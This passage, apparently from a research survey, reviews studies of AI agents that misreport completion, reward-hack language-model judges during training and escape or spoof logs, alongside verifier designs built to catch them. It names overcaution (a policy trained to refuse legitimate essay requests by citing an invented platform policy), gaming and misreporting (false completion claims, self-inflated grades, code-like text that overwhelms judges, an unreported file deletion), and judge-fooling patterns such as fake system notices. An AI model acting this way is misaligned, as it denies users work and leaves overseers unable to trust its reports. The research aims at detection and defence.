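AISI found no clear relationship between how capable a model was and how often it cheated. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 14.1 per cent of runs (67 of 475), GPT-5.5 in 11.4 per cent, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6 per cent, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1 per cent and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent. If the other models had about as many runs as GPT-5.4, the differences among the three OpenAI models could be due to chance. All the rates are minimums, because AISI's automated monitor may miss some attempts.

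A later test found much lower rates for the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which covers 20 models and averages results over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates of 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), adds 4.1 per cent for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs.

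Gray Swan's figures cannot show how much OpenAI's and Anthropic's models improved after AISI's tests, because the tasks and definitions differ. Gray Swan also counts behaviour that involves no false result. In one example Faisal describes, an agent freed up storage by deleting a file another team was using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

The Trust Layer study allows a closer comparison because Sediqin and colleagues later ran three newer models on the same tasks with the same judge. False claims of completion fell from 55 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 4 for Sonnet 5.5, and from 17 for Claude Opus 5 to 6 for Opus 5.5. Gamed runs fell much less, from 14 to 13 for Sonnet and from 10 to 6 for Opus. Sonnet 5.5 therefore reported the outcome of its work far more accurately than Sonnet 4.6, but it gave answers without visibly working them out almost as often. In six of its 13 gamed runs,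 it copied a value from the prompt, so only about half involved fabrication, well below the range for the original five agents.

The third newer model, Grok 4.7, had 42 gamed runs, all of them fabrications, and 13 false claims of completion. It also did badly on Gray Swan's benchmark, so newer models do not always report results honestly. AISI likewise concluded that how a developer trains a model substantially affects how much it cheats, and that capability alone does not explain the differences.

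## Training an agent against a judge

Most of the misleading text in the experiments so far came from people or models that set out to mislead. In *Gaming the Judge*, for example, the researchers had a model rewrite each agent's reasoning. An agent in training isn't told to mislead. It gets only a score for each attempt, and it may or may not come across wording that a judge wrongly accepts. The agent that Lee and colleagues studied did not learn to cut its explanations short, but it had at most 38 attempts. Reinforcement learning can give a model tens of thousands, with the judge's score as its only reward.

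### How a mistaken verdict becomes a habit

A common form of reinforcement learning is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model in training, known as the policy, writes several answers to the same task, often eight. The judge scores each answer, and the algorithm compares that score with the others in the group:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

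The algorithm then adjusts the model to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The adjusted model writes the next batch of answers, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose a problem is too hard for the model and all eight answers are wrong. Seven are honest attempts, and the judge gives them 0. The eighth skips the work and claims that a proof confirms the answer, and the judge gives it 1. The group average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.354, so the answer with the false assurance has an advantage of about 2.5, and each honest attempt has an advantage of about −0.35. Training on these advantages makes the model slightly more likely to produce such assurances. If the judge keeps accepting them, they receive more rewards in the next batch and become even more common.

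The formula includes the judge's score but not whether the answer is correct, so accepting a wrong answer reinforces it exactly as accepting a correct one would. The model doesn't need to intend to deceive the judge or know why the wording worked. However, it must produce the wording at least occasionally for training to reinforce it. The judge must also accept that wording more often than it accepts the model's other answers, because if it accepts all eight answers, every advantage is zero.

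### Models that set their own reward

A judge is easiest to mislead when it repeats whatever grade the agent reports. Africa and Ting (2026) trained models under this arrangement in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* Wireheading means manipulating the measurement of a reward instead of doing the task it is supposed to measure.

The experiment had three conditions. In Control, the model answered and its reward was an external measure of accuracy. In Honest, it also graded its own answer from 0 to 1, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In Selfgrade, the grade was the reward. The Honest and Selfgrade prompts were identical, so any difference in results should come from tying the reward to the grade.

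Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B for 500 rounds on each of three tasks: deciding whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. On summarisation, Llama's reward under Selfgrade rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. Under Control, its reward and accuracy were both about 0.20.

The paper measures grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. Under Selfgrade, inflation was about 0.92 for summarisation and 0.20 for film reviews. Under Honest, it was about 0.55 for summarisation and close to zero or negative for the other two tasks. Linking the grade to the reward therefore added about 0.37 on summarisation, while the other 0.55 or so was present without any incentive to inflate.

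Some of that remaining gap may come from the measure of accuracy. Africa and Ting scored summaries with ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. A good summary in different words scores low, so a model that grades it highly is not necessarily overconfident. This limitation does not explain why accuracy was four times higher under Control than under Selfgrade.

The paper also proves that always reporting a grade of 1 is the agent's best strategy if it can always do so and honest work earns at most r on average, where r is less than 1. Each honest step then earns, on average, at least 1 − r less than reporting 1. The proof does not guarantee that training will find this strategy. Mistral inflated its grades on arithmetic but still got 75 per cent of the answers right. The researchers suggest that capable models may pursue reward from both correct answers and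 inflated grades. But under Selfgrade correctness itself earned no reward, so Mistral may have kept an ability it already had.

The same can happen when a model judges its own answers in a separate step. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B answer primary-school maths problems and then judge its answers without seeing the correct answers. Training then favoured the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20 per cent. When Zhou instead rewarded agreement with the correct answer, accuracy rose by about three percentage points and the gap between acceptance and accuracy barely changed, so the inflation came from the judge's reward and not the training method.

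The new errors also misled judges that were not used in the training. A panel of three models from different developers, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, passed 44 per cent of the wrong answers before training and 55 per cent afterwards.

Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without showing its working. The judge's acceptance rate can exceed accuracy only if the judge accepts wrong answers, so a model that is right 20 per cent of the time allows a gap of up to 80 points. When the models could reason step by step and started from an accuracy of 76 to 88 per cent, the gap was only 9 to 13 points.

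### Judges that are larger than the model in training

Using a different model as the judge easily avoids self-grading. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small policies on the same type of maths problem against judges of various sizes, for a total of 12 policy-judge pairs. The judges saw the problem and the policy's solution but not the correct answer. The next table shows results for a 0.5-billion-parameter policy on 200 problems it had not trained on.

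| Judge | Answers accepted, before → after 150 steps | Answers correct, before → after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Acceptance rose in all 11 pairs for which Wang recorded it, but average accuracy did not rise by more than four points in any of the 12 pairs. A direct reward for correct answers raised the accuracy of the larger policy (1.5 billion parameters) by 5.4 points but produced no detectable gain for the smaller one, so the judge may not have caused the lack of improvement in the last row of the table. The judge is a more likely cause of the falls in the other two rows, because accuracy under the direct reward ended about where it started.

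Larger judges within a family were harder to mislead, but size did not reliably predict this across families. Late in training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 47 per cent of the small policy's wrong answers, an 8-billion Llama judge accepted 76 per cent, and a 7-billion OLMo judge accepted 89 per cent. Even a judge much larger than the model it scores can be misled. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) describes a 235-billion-parameter judge that gave high scores to predictions from a 7-billion-parameter model in training, although the predictions showed no real understanding of the agent's environment.

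The wrong solutions that the judge accepted in Wang's study looked like ordinary work. In one problem, three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy worked out each number correctly but gave their sum as 31 instead of 41, and the judge, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, accepted the solution. Training had favoured answers that read like correct ones, and the policy had not learned an obvious trick such as praising itself.

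With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the small policy's accuracy on its training attempts rose from 24 to 39 per cent, which a developer could easily have mistaken for progress. Wang found that accuracy rose mostly because the policy's answers had become less random. The policy gave its preferred answers more consistently, but those answers were correct no more often than before.

### Code-like text in place of an answer

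Developers also use judges' verdicts to train agents that operate software. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of such work, lists keeping a judge reliable during prolonged training as an open problem. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes how one such agent learned to defeat its judge.

Gaia2 is a benchmark of tasks on a simulated smartphone with apps such as email, messages and a calendar. When the agent takes an action that changes something, the verifier compares that action with a reference solution. It requires an exact match for fields such as an email's identifier. For free text, such as the body of a message, it uses a language model to judge whether the agent's version is equivalent to the reference.

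Most tasks require the agent to make several changes, and exact checks cover parts of them. In a search task, such as finding the city where most of the user's friends live, the only action that counts is sending the answer, so the result depends almost entirely on how the judge evaluates a message the agent wrote.

When Froger and colleagues used an early version of this verifier as the reward for training, the agent learned on its own to fill its messages with text that looked like increasingly complex code. In their example, the user asked which contact shared the most calendar events with them. The agent replied with a normal sentence followed by a long series of nested conditions that never named anyone, and the judge passed it. According to the researchers, such outputs overwhelmed the judge.

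The researchers then gave the judge a second question, about the style of the text, which was the same for every task and did not depend on the correct answer. In later training runs, the added question stopped this exploit, and the researchers saw no further reward hacking. They do not report how often the exploit occurred before or after the change, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

In a separate test on 450 runs labelled by people, 99 per cent of the runs that the finished verifier passed were real successes. The 450 runs came from various models attempting the benchmark, so they are a good sample of the mistakes agents ordinarily make. They provide less evidence about what an agent might learn to write after thousands of attempts to satisfy that particular verifier.

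An agent can learn to satisfy any check that feeds into its reward. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) cites a 2025 finding that penalising an agent's visible reasoning can change the reasoning more than the behaviour.

### Judges that reason before they score

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether a judge that reasons at length is harder to exploit than one that gives a score immediately, using open-ended requests such as essays and advice. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as a "gold standard" and trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9, some by reasoning first and others by giving only the score. The researchers then trained three policies against the small judges and scored the policies' responses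 with the gold standard.

When the training judge did not reason, the policies' scores from it rose, in most cases to the maximum, but their scores from the gold standard eventually fell. A larger judge only delayed the fall. When the training judge did reason, both scores rose, with the gold standard's rising slowly for roughly the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

When the researchers read the answers, they found that the policy trained from Llama-3.1-8B had only appeared to succeed. It had learned to refuse requests. When a user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to succeed, it replied that the platform's policy did not allow it to write essays. It then marked the end of its response, praised the refusal as correct, and quoted an invented policy that prohibited exactly this request. The researchers inspected more than 100 of its outputs and found the same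 strategy throughout.

The gold standard's high score was therefore a second mistake. The invented policy also worked on a judge outside the experiment. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares answers, the trained model scored 89.6 per cent, above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini and just below o3. It scored only 39.1 per cent on the benchmark's harder general prompts. Models trained from the two Qwen models did not do as well, so the strategy may suit some starting models better than others.

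Warnings in the judge's prompt did not prevent this. The researchers had seen similar tricks in early trials and wrote rules against them before the main experiment. They later added rules aimed at this pattern, but the gold standard still did not detect it.

Testing the judges in advance would not have revealed the difference between them either. A non-reasoning judge with 14 billion parameters scored 87.8 for agreement with the gold standard, where 100 is perfect, and a reasoning judge with 4 billion scored 85.9. Yet the gold standard's scores fell for the policy trained with the first judge and rose for the policy trained with the second. A third judge, which learned to reason without seeing the gold standard's own reasoning, scored 85.1, and the policies trained with it misled only that judge. One explanation is that the small judges that copied the gold standard's reasoning also acquired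 its weaknesses, so a policy that learned to exploit a small judge could also exploit the larger gold standard.

### Fitting the instructions to the judge's vocabulary

An agent can also adapt to its judge without any change to its model. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) reports on systems in which a second model, the optimiser, repeatedly rewrites an agent's instructions to raise the agent's score. One group of agents reviewed contracts for violations, and a judge compared each agent's explanation of a violation with a human reviewer's.

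The judge gave heavy weight to certain standard terms, so the optimiser made the agent begin every explanation with a fixed passage full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, while the agent's precision in identifying violations did not change. Nothing in the record of earlier edits had pointed the optimiser to this weighting.

Wahi describes the whole gain as lexical camouflage. That may be too strong, because the same kind of judge also failed correct explanations that lacked a standard phrase. Adding the phrase could turn some of those false fails into deserved passes, which would also leave the agent's precision unchanged. The two percentages probably cover different numbers of cases, since no suite size in the paper could produce both. Still, a developer who saw only the pass rate would have concluded that the agent had become much better at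 its job.

### Which weaknesses an agent will exploit

Judges have many weaknesses, and agents in training exploit only some of them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which ones from measurements taken before training. They trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to solve maths problems, using a judge that compared each answer with the correct one. They studied 14 known patterns that some judges mistake for a correct answer, including a lone punctuation mark, a fake system notice and a bare claim that the answer has been proved.

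They calculate what they call a pattern's exposure:

exposure = (policy's rate of producing the pattern) × (judge's rate of accepting it) × (responses per training step)

This is the number of rewards that the pattern should earn per step when training starts. In one run, the policy claimed that an advanced method had confirmed its answer in 2.13 per cent of responses. The judge accepted this claim 61 per cent of the time, and there were 256 responses per step:

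0.0213 × 0.61 × 256 ≈ 3.33

The judge was even more likely to accept a claim that known theorems proved the answer, at 90 per cent, but the policy made that claim in only 0.59 per cent of responses. This claim's exposure was about 1.35, so the prediction was that the policy would exploit the first claim first, which it did at step 60.

This was one of six runs designed to make one pattern more common and the other more acceptable to the judge. The table shows one run from each of the three pairings.

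| Judge | Pattern | Policy's rate | Judge's acceptance | Exposure | Exploited first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | "Advanced method" claim | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Yes |
| | "Known theorems" claim | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Lone punctuation mark | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | Yes |
| | Opening phrase with no answer | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | No |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | "Known theorems" claim | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Yes |
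| | Fake system notice | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | No |

The pattern with the higher exposure came first in all six runs. Choosing by the judge's acceptance rate alone would have given the wrong pattern in the first two pairings, and choosing by the policy's own rate would have given the wrong one in the third.

The main experiment had 36 runs with seven judges, and the policy exploited a weakness in 12 of the runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest acceptance rate in six, and the highest production rate in two. These 12 runs began from only three versions of the policy, so they provide less evidence than 12 independent runs would.

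On hard problems, the policy exploited a weakness in 12 of the 13 runs where some exposure reached 1.92, and in none of the eight where every exposure was lower. One judge, xVerify, accepted each pattern on at most 0.4 per cent of problems, and no policy exploited it. Another judge accepted a lone punctuation mark on 63 per cent of problems, and policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model it was built from accepted the mark on 13 per cent, and policies exploited that model in one run of three. On ordinary answers, however, the judge was more accurate than the model it was built from.

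No policy exploited a judge on easy problems, even when a pattern's exposure reached 9.4. The GRPO formula helps explain this, because it gives an accepted response a smaller advantage when the judge accepts more of the responses. On hard problems, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of all responses, so an accepted trick had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems, they accepted about two-thirds, mostly because the answers were right, and the advantage was only 0.7 to 0.8. A policy that can usually solve the problem gains little from a trick that works 60 per cent of the time.

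For the same reason, exposure gave one wrong prediction. In four further runs, the researchers made the verifier reject one pattern by rule, as a developer might after discovering it. Exposure correctly predicted the next pattern in three of these runs, but in the fourth it predicted the fake system notice. The judge accepted this notice 30 per cent of the time, hardly more than the 26 per cent acceptance rate for the policy's outputs overall. Lyu and colleagues propose another score that subtracts the judge's usual acceptance rate. It was also wrong about the fourth run, although it ranked the eventual winner second, while exposure ranked it third.

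In two runs, the researchers blocked the pattern that the policy had originally exploited first. The policy exploited another pattern instead, only 10 steps later than the original exploit in one run and 20 steps later in the other. Exposure predicts only the first exploit. In three of the six runs with two patterns, the policy later took up the second pattern, and by the end the second had replaced the first. In each case, the judge accepted the second pattern more often. Once most responses contain a pattern that works 69 per cent of the time, one that works 86 per cent of the time has an advantage.

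The original policy used one of the 14 patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses. Even a judge that accepted all 19 would have given it less than 0.03 rewards per step, too few for training to produce any exploitation. The researchers therefore first trained the policy on examples that included the patterns. About a quarter of the examples contained a pattern in the main runs, and between 3 and 3.8 per cent did in the six runs with two patterns. The results show how training amplifies a trick that the policy already uses occasionally, but not how often a policy would come up with one by itself.

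An audit of this kind also covers only the patterns on its list. It would have given no exposure figure for the code-like messages in Gaia2 or the invented platform policies, because nobody had thought of them. A low figure also doesn't rule out trouble in a longer run. In the main experiment, a pattern began to spread rapidly after it had earned at least 234 rewards. At 0.03 rewards per step, that would take about 8,000 steps if the rate never changed, and these runs lasted 300 steps. The policies that Liu and colleagues trained against reasoning judges began their sharp rise only after at least 700 steps, so a 300-step trial would have missed it.

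## Verifier designs that depend less on the agent's word

Blocking a trick that fools a judge may not help for long, because an agent in training can soon find another. A developer can instead change the evidence the judge uses, so that the agent earns less reward through wording alone.

### Letting the recorded state decide

In *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent writes a verifier program for each task before anyone attempts it. The coding agent sees the task statement and the starting environment, but no solutions. It also receives an "evidence header", which lists what the finished verifier can read. For τ²-bench, a benchmark with simulated airline and bank customers, the list contains the conversation and the database before and after the run.

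The header ranks the database above the conversation as evidence. If comparing the two database states can show whether a requirement was met, the verifier must use that result, even if the conversation contradicts it. The verifier uses the conversation only for matters that leave no trace in the database. If none of the listed evidence can show whether the agent met a requirement, the coding agent must declare the requirement unchecked instead of inventing a test for it.

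In one banking task, the agent had to confirm a customer's identity before telling her whether she qualified for a fee rebate. The researchers took a successful run and deleted the call that recorded the identity check. The conversation still contained the customer's date of birth, and a verifier written without the Veritas additions accepted that as proof. The Veritas verifier found no new entry in the database's verification history and rejected the run.

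Veritas has two other components. One is a library of 19,603 rules covering obligations that a task leaves unstated, such as baggage allowances. The other is a set of nine authoring principles for the coding agent, such as failing a run that merely claims success and accepting correct work in an unexpected form. The researchers removed each component in turn and measured how well the resulting verifiers agreed with the benchmark's official verdicts. On their scale, 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and a missing verdict counts as an error.

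| Version tested on τ²-bench | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Full Veritas | 0.787 |
| Without the evidence header | 0.726 |
| Without the rule library | 0.472 |
| Without the authoring principles | 0.250 |
| Without any of the three | 0.563 |

Removing the header is the closest test of the rule that state determines the verdict, and it lowered the score by only 0.061. Two runs of an identical set-up with another coding agent, Claude Code, differed by 0.083, so the drop could be due to chance. The library mattered much more, but its airline and banking rules came from other material in the same benchmark, so a developer with a new kind of task would have to collect such rules first. With the header and the library but no authoring principles, the coding agent wrote more checks, rejected more correct runs and did worse than with no additions.

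Veritas used 97 million input tokens over 58 tasks, compared with 104.5 million for the same coding agent without the additions. On Terminal-Bench, which the researchers added after fixing the design, Veritas scored 0.465 and the best of seven ordinary coding agents scored 0.387. Those results used the model GLM-5.2. With GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's own Codex did better than Veritas on all three benchmarks where the researchers could compare them by official verdicts.

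The main weakness of the Veritas verifiers is that they are too strict. On Terminal-Bench, they rejected 97 per cent of attempts that did nothing, but they accepted only 45 per cent of the benchmark's own reference solutions. An agent trained on these verdicts would get no reward for a lot of correct work.

The database's state alone can also be too little evidence to judge an agent by. In 24 of the airline tasks, the right response leaves the database unchanged, for instance because the airline's policy forbids what the customer wants. An agent that does nothing also leaves it unchanged, and the official verifier gave such an agent full marks on 23 of these tasks. Zhang and colleagues excluded these tasks from their comparison.

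Even when a requirement is declared unchecked, the verifier can still pass a run that violates it. The declaration helps only if a developer reads it and finds a way to record the missing evidence.

### Re-running the agent's claims

Comparing states can show that a file changed, but not that the program in it works. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs new checks on a copy of the environment as the agent left it.

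The system divides verification among six language-model roles. One breaks the agent's account into separate claims. Another works out what the task requires without seeing that account, so that the agent cannot redefine success as, say, passing the tests it was given. The remaining roles challenge the requirements, propose a check for each, run the checks and review the results. An ordinary program then computes the verdict, which no language model can set directly. If the only support for a result is the record of the agent's own tool calls, the verdict is "unverified".

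The researchers tested the system on 445 recorded runs of Terminal-Bench, five for each of 89 tasks. For each task, the verifier had to pick the best run. The choice could not matter in 53 tasks, because all five runs had passed or all five had failed.

| Verifier | Successful choices, all 89 tasks | Successful choices, 36 mixed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-as-a-Verifier | 80 | 30 |
| Judge that scores the transcript, same model | 74 | 24 |
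| Best published version of that judge, another model | About 78 | About 28 |

The system leads the best published judge by about two tasks. Ties may also have helped it, because it received credit if any of the runs tied for first place had passed, and a method with a few broad verdicts is more likely to produce ties than one with fine-grained scores.

Two of the six failures on mixed tasks came from checks that used the agent's own finished work as the standard. In one, the agent had to recover a damaged database, and the verifier tested the recovery against the agent's repaired database. Using a stronger model in every role did not fix this. In two other failures, the verifier read a clause too literally and rejected the only successful run. In the last two, it could not run the decisive check.

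A related mistake occurred on a task that asked for the fifth most similar document in a collection. The verifier confirmed the answer by checking it against the agent's recorded ranking, but that ranking was what the agent had got wrong. The stronger model did help here, because it certified only what the log and the file contained and returned "partial" instead of "verified".

The checks can also find faults that nobody recorded. One task asked for a fast program to compute the largest eigenvalue of a small matrix and its eigenvector. The benchmark tested correctness on nine matrices and passed the agent's program. The verifier searched through 4,083 matrices and found one, with entries around 10²³, where rounding errors made the program return the wrong eigenvector. The researchers call this reward hacking. It looks more like a numerical fault that the benchmark missed, although the agent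 kept the code after its own stress test showed a similar failure.

An agent produces a run in about three minutes, but certifying it takes tens of minutes. An agent that could consult the verifier while it worked solved 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks, up from 63. Working time also increased about tenfold, so some of the gain may have come from the extra effort rather than the quality of the checks.

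### Tracing each claim to its source

Looking up a source takes less work than redoing the task. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru et al., 2026) presents Sauron, a verifier in which one model investigates a run and must give a location for each fact it uses. A program retrieves the content at that location and compares exact values. If a claim needs interpretation, a second model judges it from the retrieved passage alone. A claim with no retrievable source cannot support a verdict.

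In one example, an agent had to track a user's spending and update a savings report. The saved report gave a total of $1,147 for Amazon, but the account data the agent had retrieved gave $1,832.48. Sauron found both figures and marked the requirement as unmet. A judge that saw only the report would have had nothing to check the wrong total against.

The researchers also inserted faults, including invented claims and actions that silently failed, into personal-assistant runs and paired each faulty run with a clean one. Two of the rival judges normally work without the full record of the run, so they gave it to those judges for this comparison.

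| Verifier | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 97% | 2% |
| Autorubric, with the full record | 84% | 13% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 78% | 42% |
| Gandalf, with the full record | 74% | 7% |

When checking for conflicts between an agent's claims and the final state, Autorubric and Gandalf flagged clean runs more often than faulty ones, even when they had the full record. Having the evidence was not enough if the judge did not compare the claims with the final state.

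On 2,586 requirements with human verdicts, Sauron scored an F1 of 0.96 for finding unmet requirements, against 0.92 for Gandalf, and cost 23 per cent less. When Sauron was given only the final state, without the record of actions, its F1 fell by 0.15. Switching off its checks on individual claims lowered F1 by only 0.03 and cut its cost by 40 per cent. On a benchmark where the verifier had to search whole recordings for errors, Sauron found more errors than Gandalf but cost about twice as much.

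Sauron's verdicts differed from the human verdicts on 65 requirements, and on 48 of those it applied the requirement more strictly. Like Veritas, it usually erred by rejecting acceptable work.

Sauron inherits any error in its sources, so, like the tracing method of Sediqin and colleagues, it can accept an invented number that the agent had a program print. None of these three teams has trained an agent against its verifier, so the agents they tested had no opportunity to learn how the verifier behaves, except for the agent that consulted Agent-as-a-Verifier within a single task.

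### Logs beyond the agent's reach

All three verifiers need a faithful record of what the agent did. *Agentic process evidence*, a design from the software company JFrog, describes how to keep one. A collector records the agent's prompts, tool calls and results, inside the program that runs the agent or on the network path between the agent and its tools. It stores the log and its signing key where the agent's tools can't reach them.

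When the agent commits a change, the collector computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each log and signs a statement that ties those logs to the change. A separate gate checks the signature and the hashes before the change can proceed, and blocks the change if the statement is missing. On GitHub, the gate has to report a failure to block the change, because GitHub treats a skipped check as satisfied.

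The paper justifies the separation by citing a review of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment. The review found spoofed tool calls in about 7 per cent of the transcripts examined, so a transcript that an agent can write to may describe calls that never happened.

JFrog reports no results from a working system. The collector also records only the calls that pass through it, so an agent with another route to the network could act without leaving an entry.

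### What a signature proves

A signer uses a private key to sign a record, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The check confirms who signed the record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that its contents are true.

Suppose the hotel agent writes that it has cancelled the booking, but the booking still stands. The software running the agent copies the sentence into a record, hashes it and signs it, and every check on the record succeeds. If the next program treats "validly signed" as "true", it accepts the agent's statement as independent evidence even though no one has checked the database.

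Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, sets out what several such mechanisms can support.

| Mechanism | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The record matches the one originally hashed | Whether the contents are true |
| Signature | The holder of a particular key signed the record | Whether the signer was honest or well informed |
| Timestamp from an outside service | The record existed by a certain time | When the event itself took place |
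| Logger | The event passed through the logger | Whether other events bypassed it |

For missing records, Brömme proposes a coverage ratio:

C = M ÷ N

C is M divided by N, where N is the number of records the rules require from a run and M is the number of those that a verifier found and validated. If the hotel's procedure requires five records and the verifier finds and validates four of them in the log, C is 0.8. The hotel must set N in advance. If it counted the records in the log instead, N would be four and C would be 1, which would hide the missing record. Even a C of 1 would not reveal the other guest's lost booking, because the rules didn't require a record of that cancellation.

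The problem is harder when the evidence comes from another organisation. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (Li and Xia, 2026) describes a company's agent that renews a cloud service. The cloud provider can see a genuine request and its effect, but not what the employee asked the agent to do. The company's log could show that, but the company controls it. Li and Xia propose collecting signed statements from each party about its own part, and keeping both versions when they conflict.

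This would improve the hotel's evidence, because the booking system could sign the status it returned and the agent's operator could sign the original instruction. If the agent then misreported the status, the signed version would contradict it. Like Brömme's model, the proposal is conceptual, and neither paper includes a test.

### How an "unverified" label disappears

A system could also pass on the agent's claim but mark it as unverified. Every summary between the agent and the decision-maker then has to keep the mark. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) tested this with 40 actions that need authorisation, such as giving a contractor access to a company's data. A language model acting as a safety monitor read a note about each action and decided whether to approve the action.

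One version of the note presented the authorisation as an unverified assertion by another agent, and a second version stated it as fact. The second version raised approval from 5 to 60 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B and from 9 to 98 per cent for Qwen2.5-14B. It also omitted who had made the claim, so the missing "unverified" label may not account for the whole effect.

Ordinary processing could remove the label. Models that compressed notes for an agent's memory lost the label's meaning in 36 to 90 per cent of cases. After a note had passed through a summariser and a memory model, three monitors approved 57 to 81 per cent of the risky actions. A better summariser kept the label's wording 98 per cent of the time, but the monitors still approved 43 to 48 per cent of the risky actions, often because the label had moved to the end of the note and no longer clearly applied to the authorisation.

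Telling the monitor to reject unverified authorisation worked for some models, but others stayed vulnerable or refused legitimate requests. Hu recommends storing the status in a separate field attached to the claim, where a summariser cannot reword it. Hu has not tested a full system that does this. All but two of the monitors were open-weight models with at most 14 billion parameters, so newer monitors may handle the notes better.

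### Giving the report less weight

Sometimes the agent's report is the only evidence that is practical to get. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) analyses how much weight a decision-maker should give to such data. Its examples include search engines that rank websites whose owners tailor their pages to the ranking, and colleges that read the test scores of students with unequal access to coaching.

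Let q be an agent's true quality and g the amount by which it inflates its report, so that the report is q + g. The designer gives the agent the score

score = b(q + g) + a

and wants it to be as close to q as possible. Here b is the weight on the report and a is a constant. Inflation earns the agent bg points but costs it g²/(2c), so it chooses g to maximise

bg − g²/(2c)

The slope of this expression is b − g/c, which is zero at g = cb. An agent therefore inflates more when the report carries more weight and when inflating is easier for that agent (a higher c).

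If c were the same for everyone, every report would be too high by the same amount, and the designer could subtract the excess through a. The harm comes from differences in c, because a high report could come from a good agent or from a mediocre one that inflates cheaply. If q and c are independent, each has a variance of 1, and the designer chooses the best a, the average squared error is

(1 − b)² + b⁴

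The first part comes from giving too little weight to real differences in quality, and the second from differences in inflation. Taking the report at face value (b = 1) gives an error of 1, the same as ignoring it (b = 0).

A designer might start at b = 1, notice that the scores are poor, and refit the weight to data on the agents' true quality. For reports produced under a weight of b, the best-fitting new weight is 1/(1 + b²), so the first refit gives 0.5. The agents then inflate less, so the second refit gives 0.8, and the third gives 0.61. The weight eventually settles near 0.68, where refitting no longer changes it and the error is 0.318.

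A designer who commits to a weight in advance should choose about 0.59, which lowers the error to 0.289. Cutting the weight slightly from 0.68 hardly worsens the fit to the current reports but makes the next reports noticeably more accurate. The designer then has to resist refitting, because the more accurate reports produced under 0.59 would seem to justify a weight of 0.74. Adopting that weight would bring the inflation back.

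Frankel and Kartik suggest extending this to several kinds of data, with the largest reduction in weight for the kind that is easiest to manipulate. A verifier with access to both a database and the agent's report would then rely more on the database.

These numbers hold only if inflating a report gets harder as the inflation grows. A website owner has to pay for each further improvement in rank, but a language model can write "99 per cent confident" as easily as "60 per cent confident". As inflation gets easier, the best weight falls towards zero. If the reported score has a maximum, as EvoMap's confidence score does, every agent can report the maximum, and the report then contains no information. The false report at the hotel took the agent no extra effort, so half the score was far too much weight to give it.

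The calculation also assumes that the designer has some trustworthy data on q. If the agent can edit the records used for refitting, inflated reports will appear accurate and the refit will increase the weight. The model also leaves out an agent's ability to choose among several truthful reports. If the agent causes damage that affects neither its report nor the designer's measure of q, changing b will not reveal it.

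### What each design would catch at the hotel

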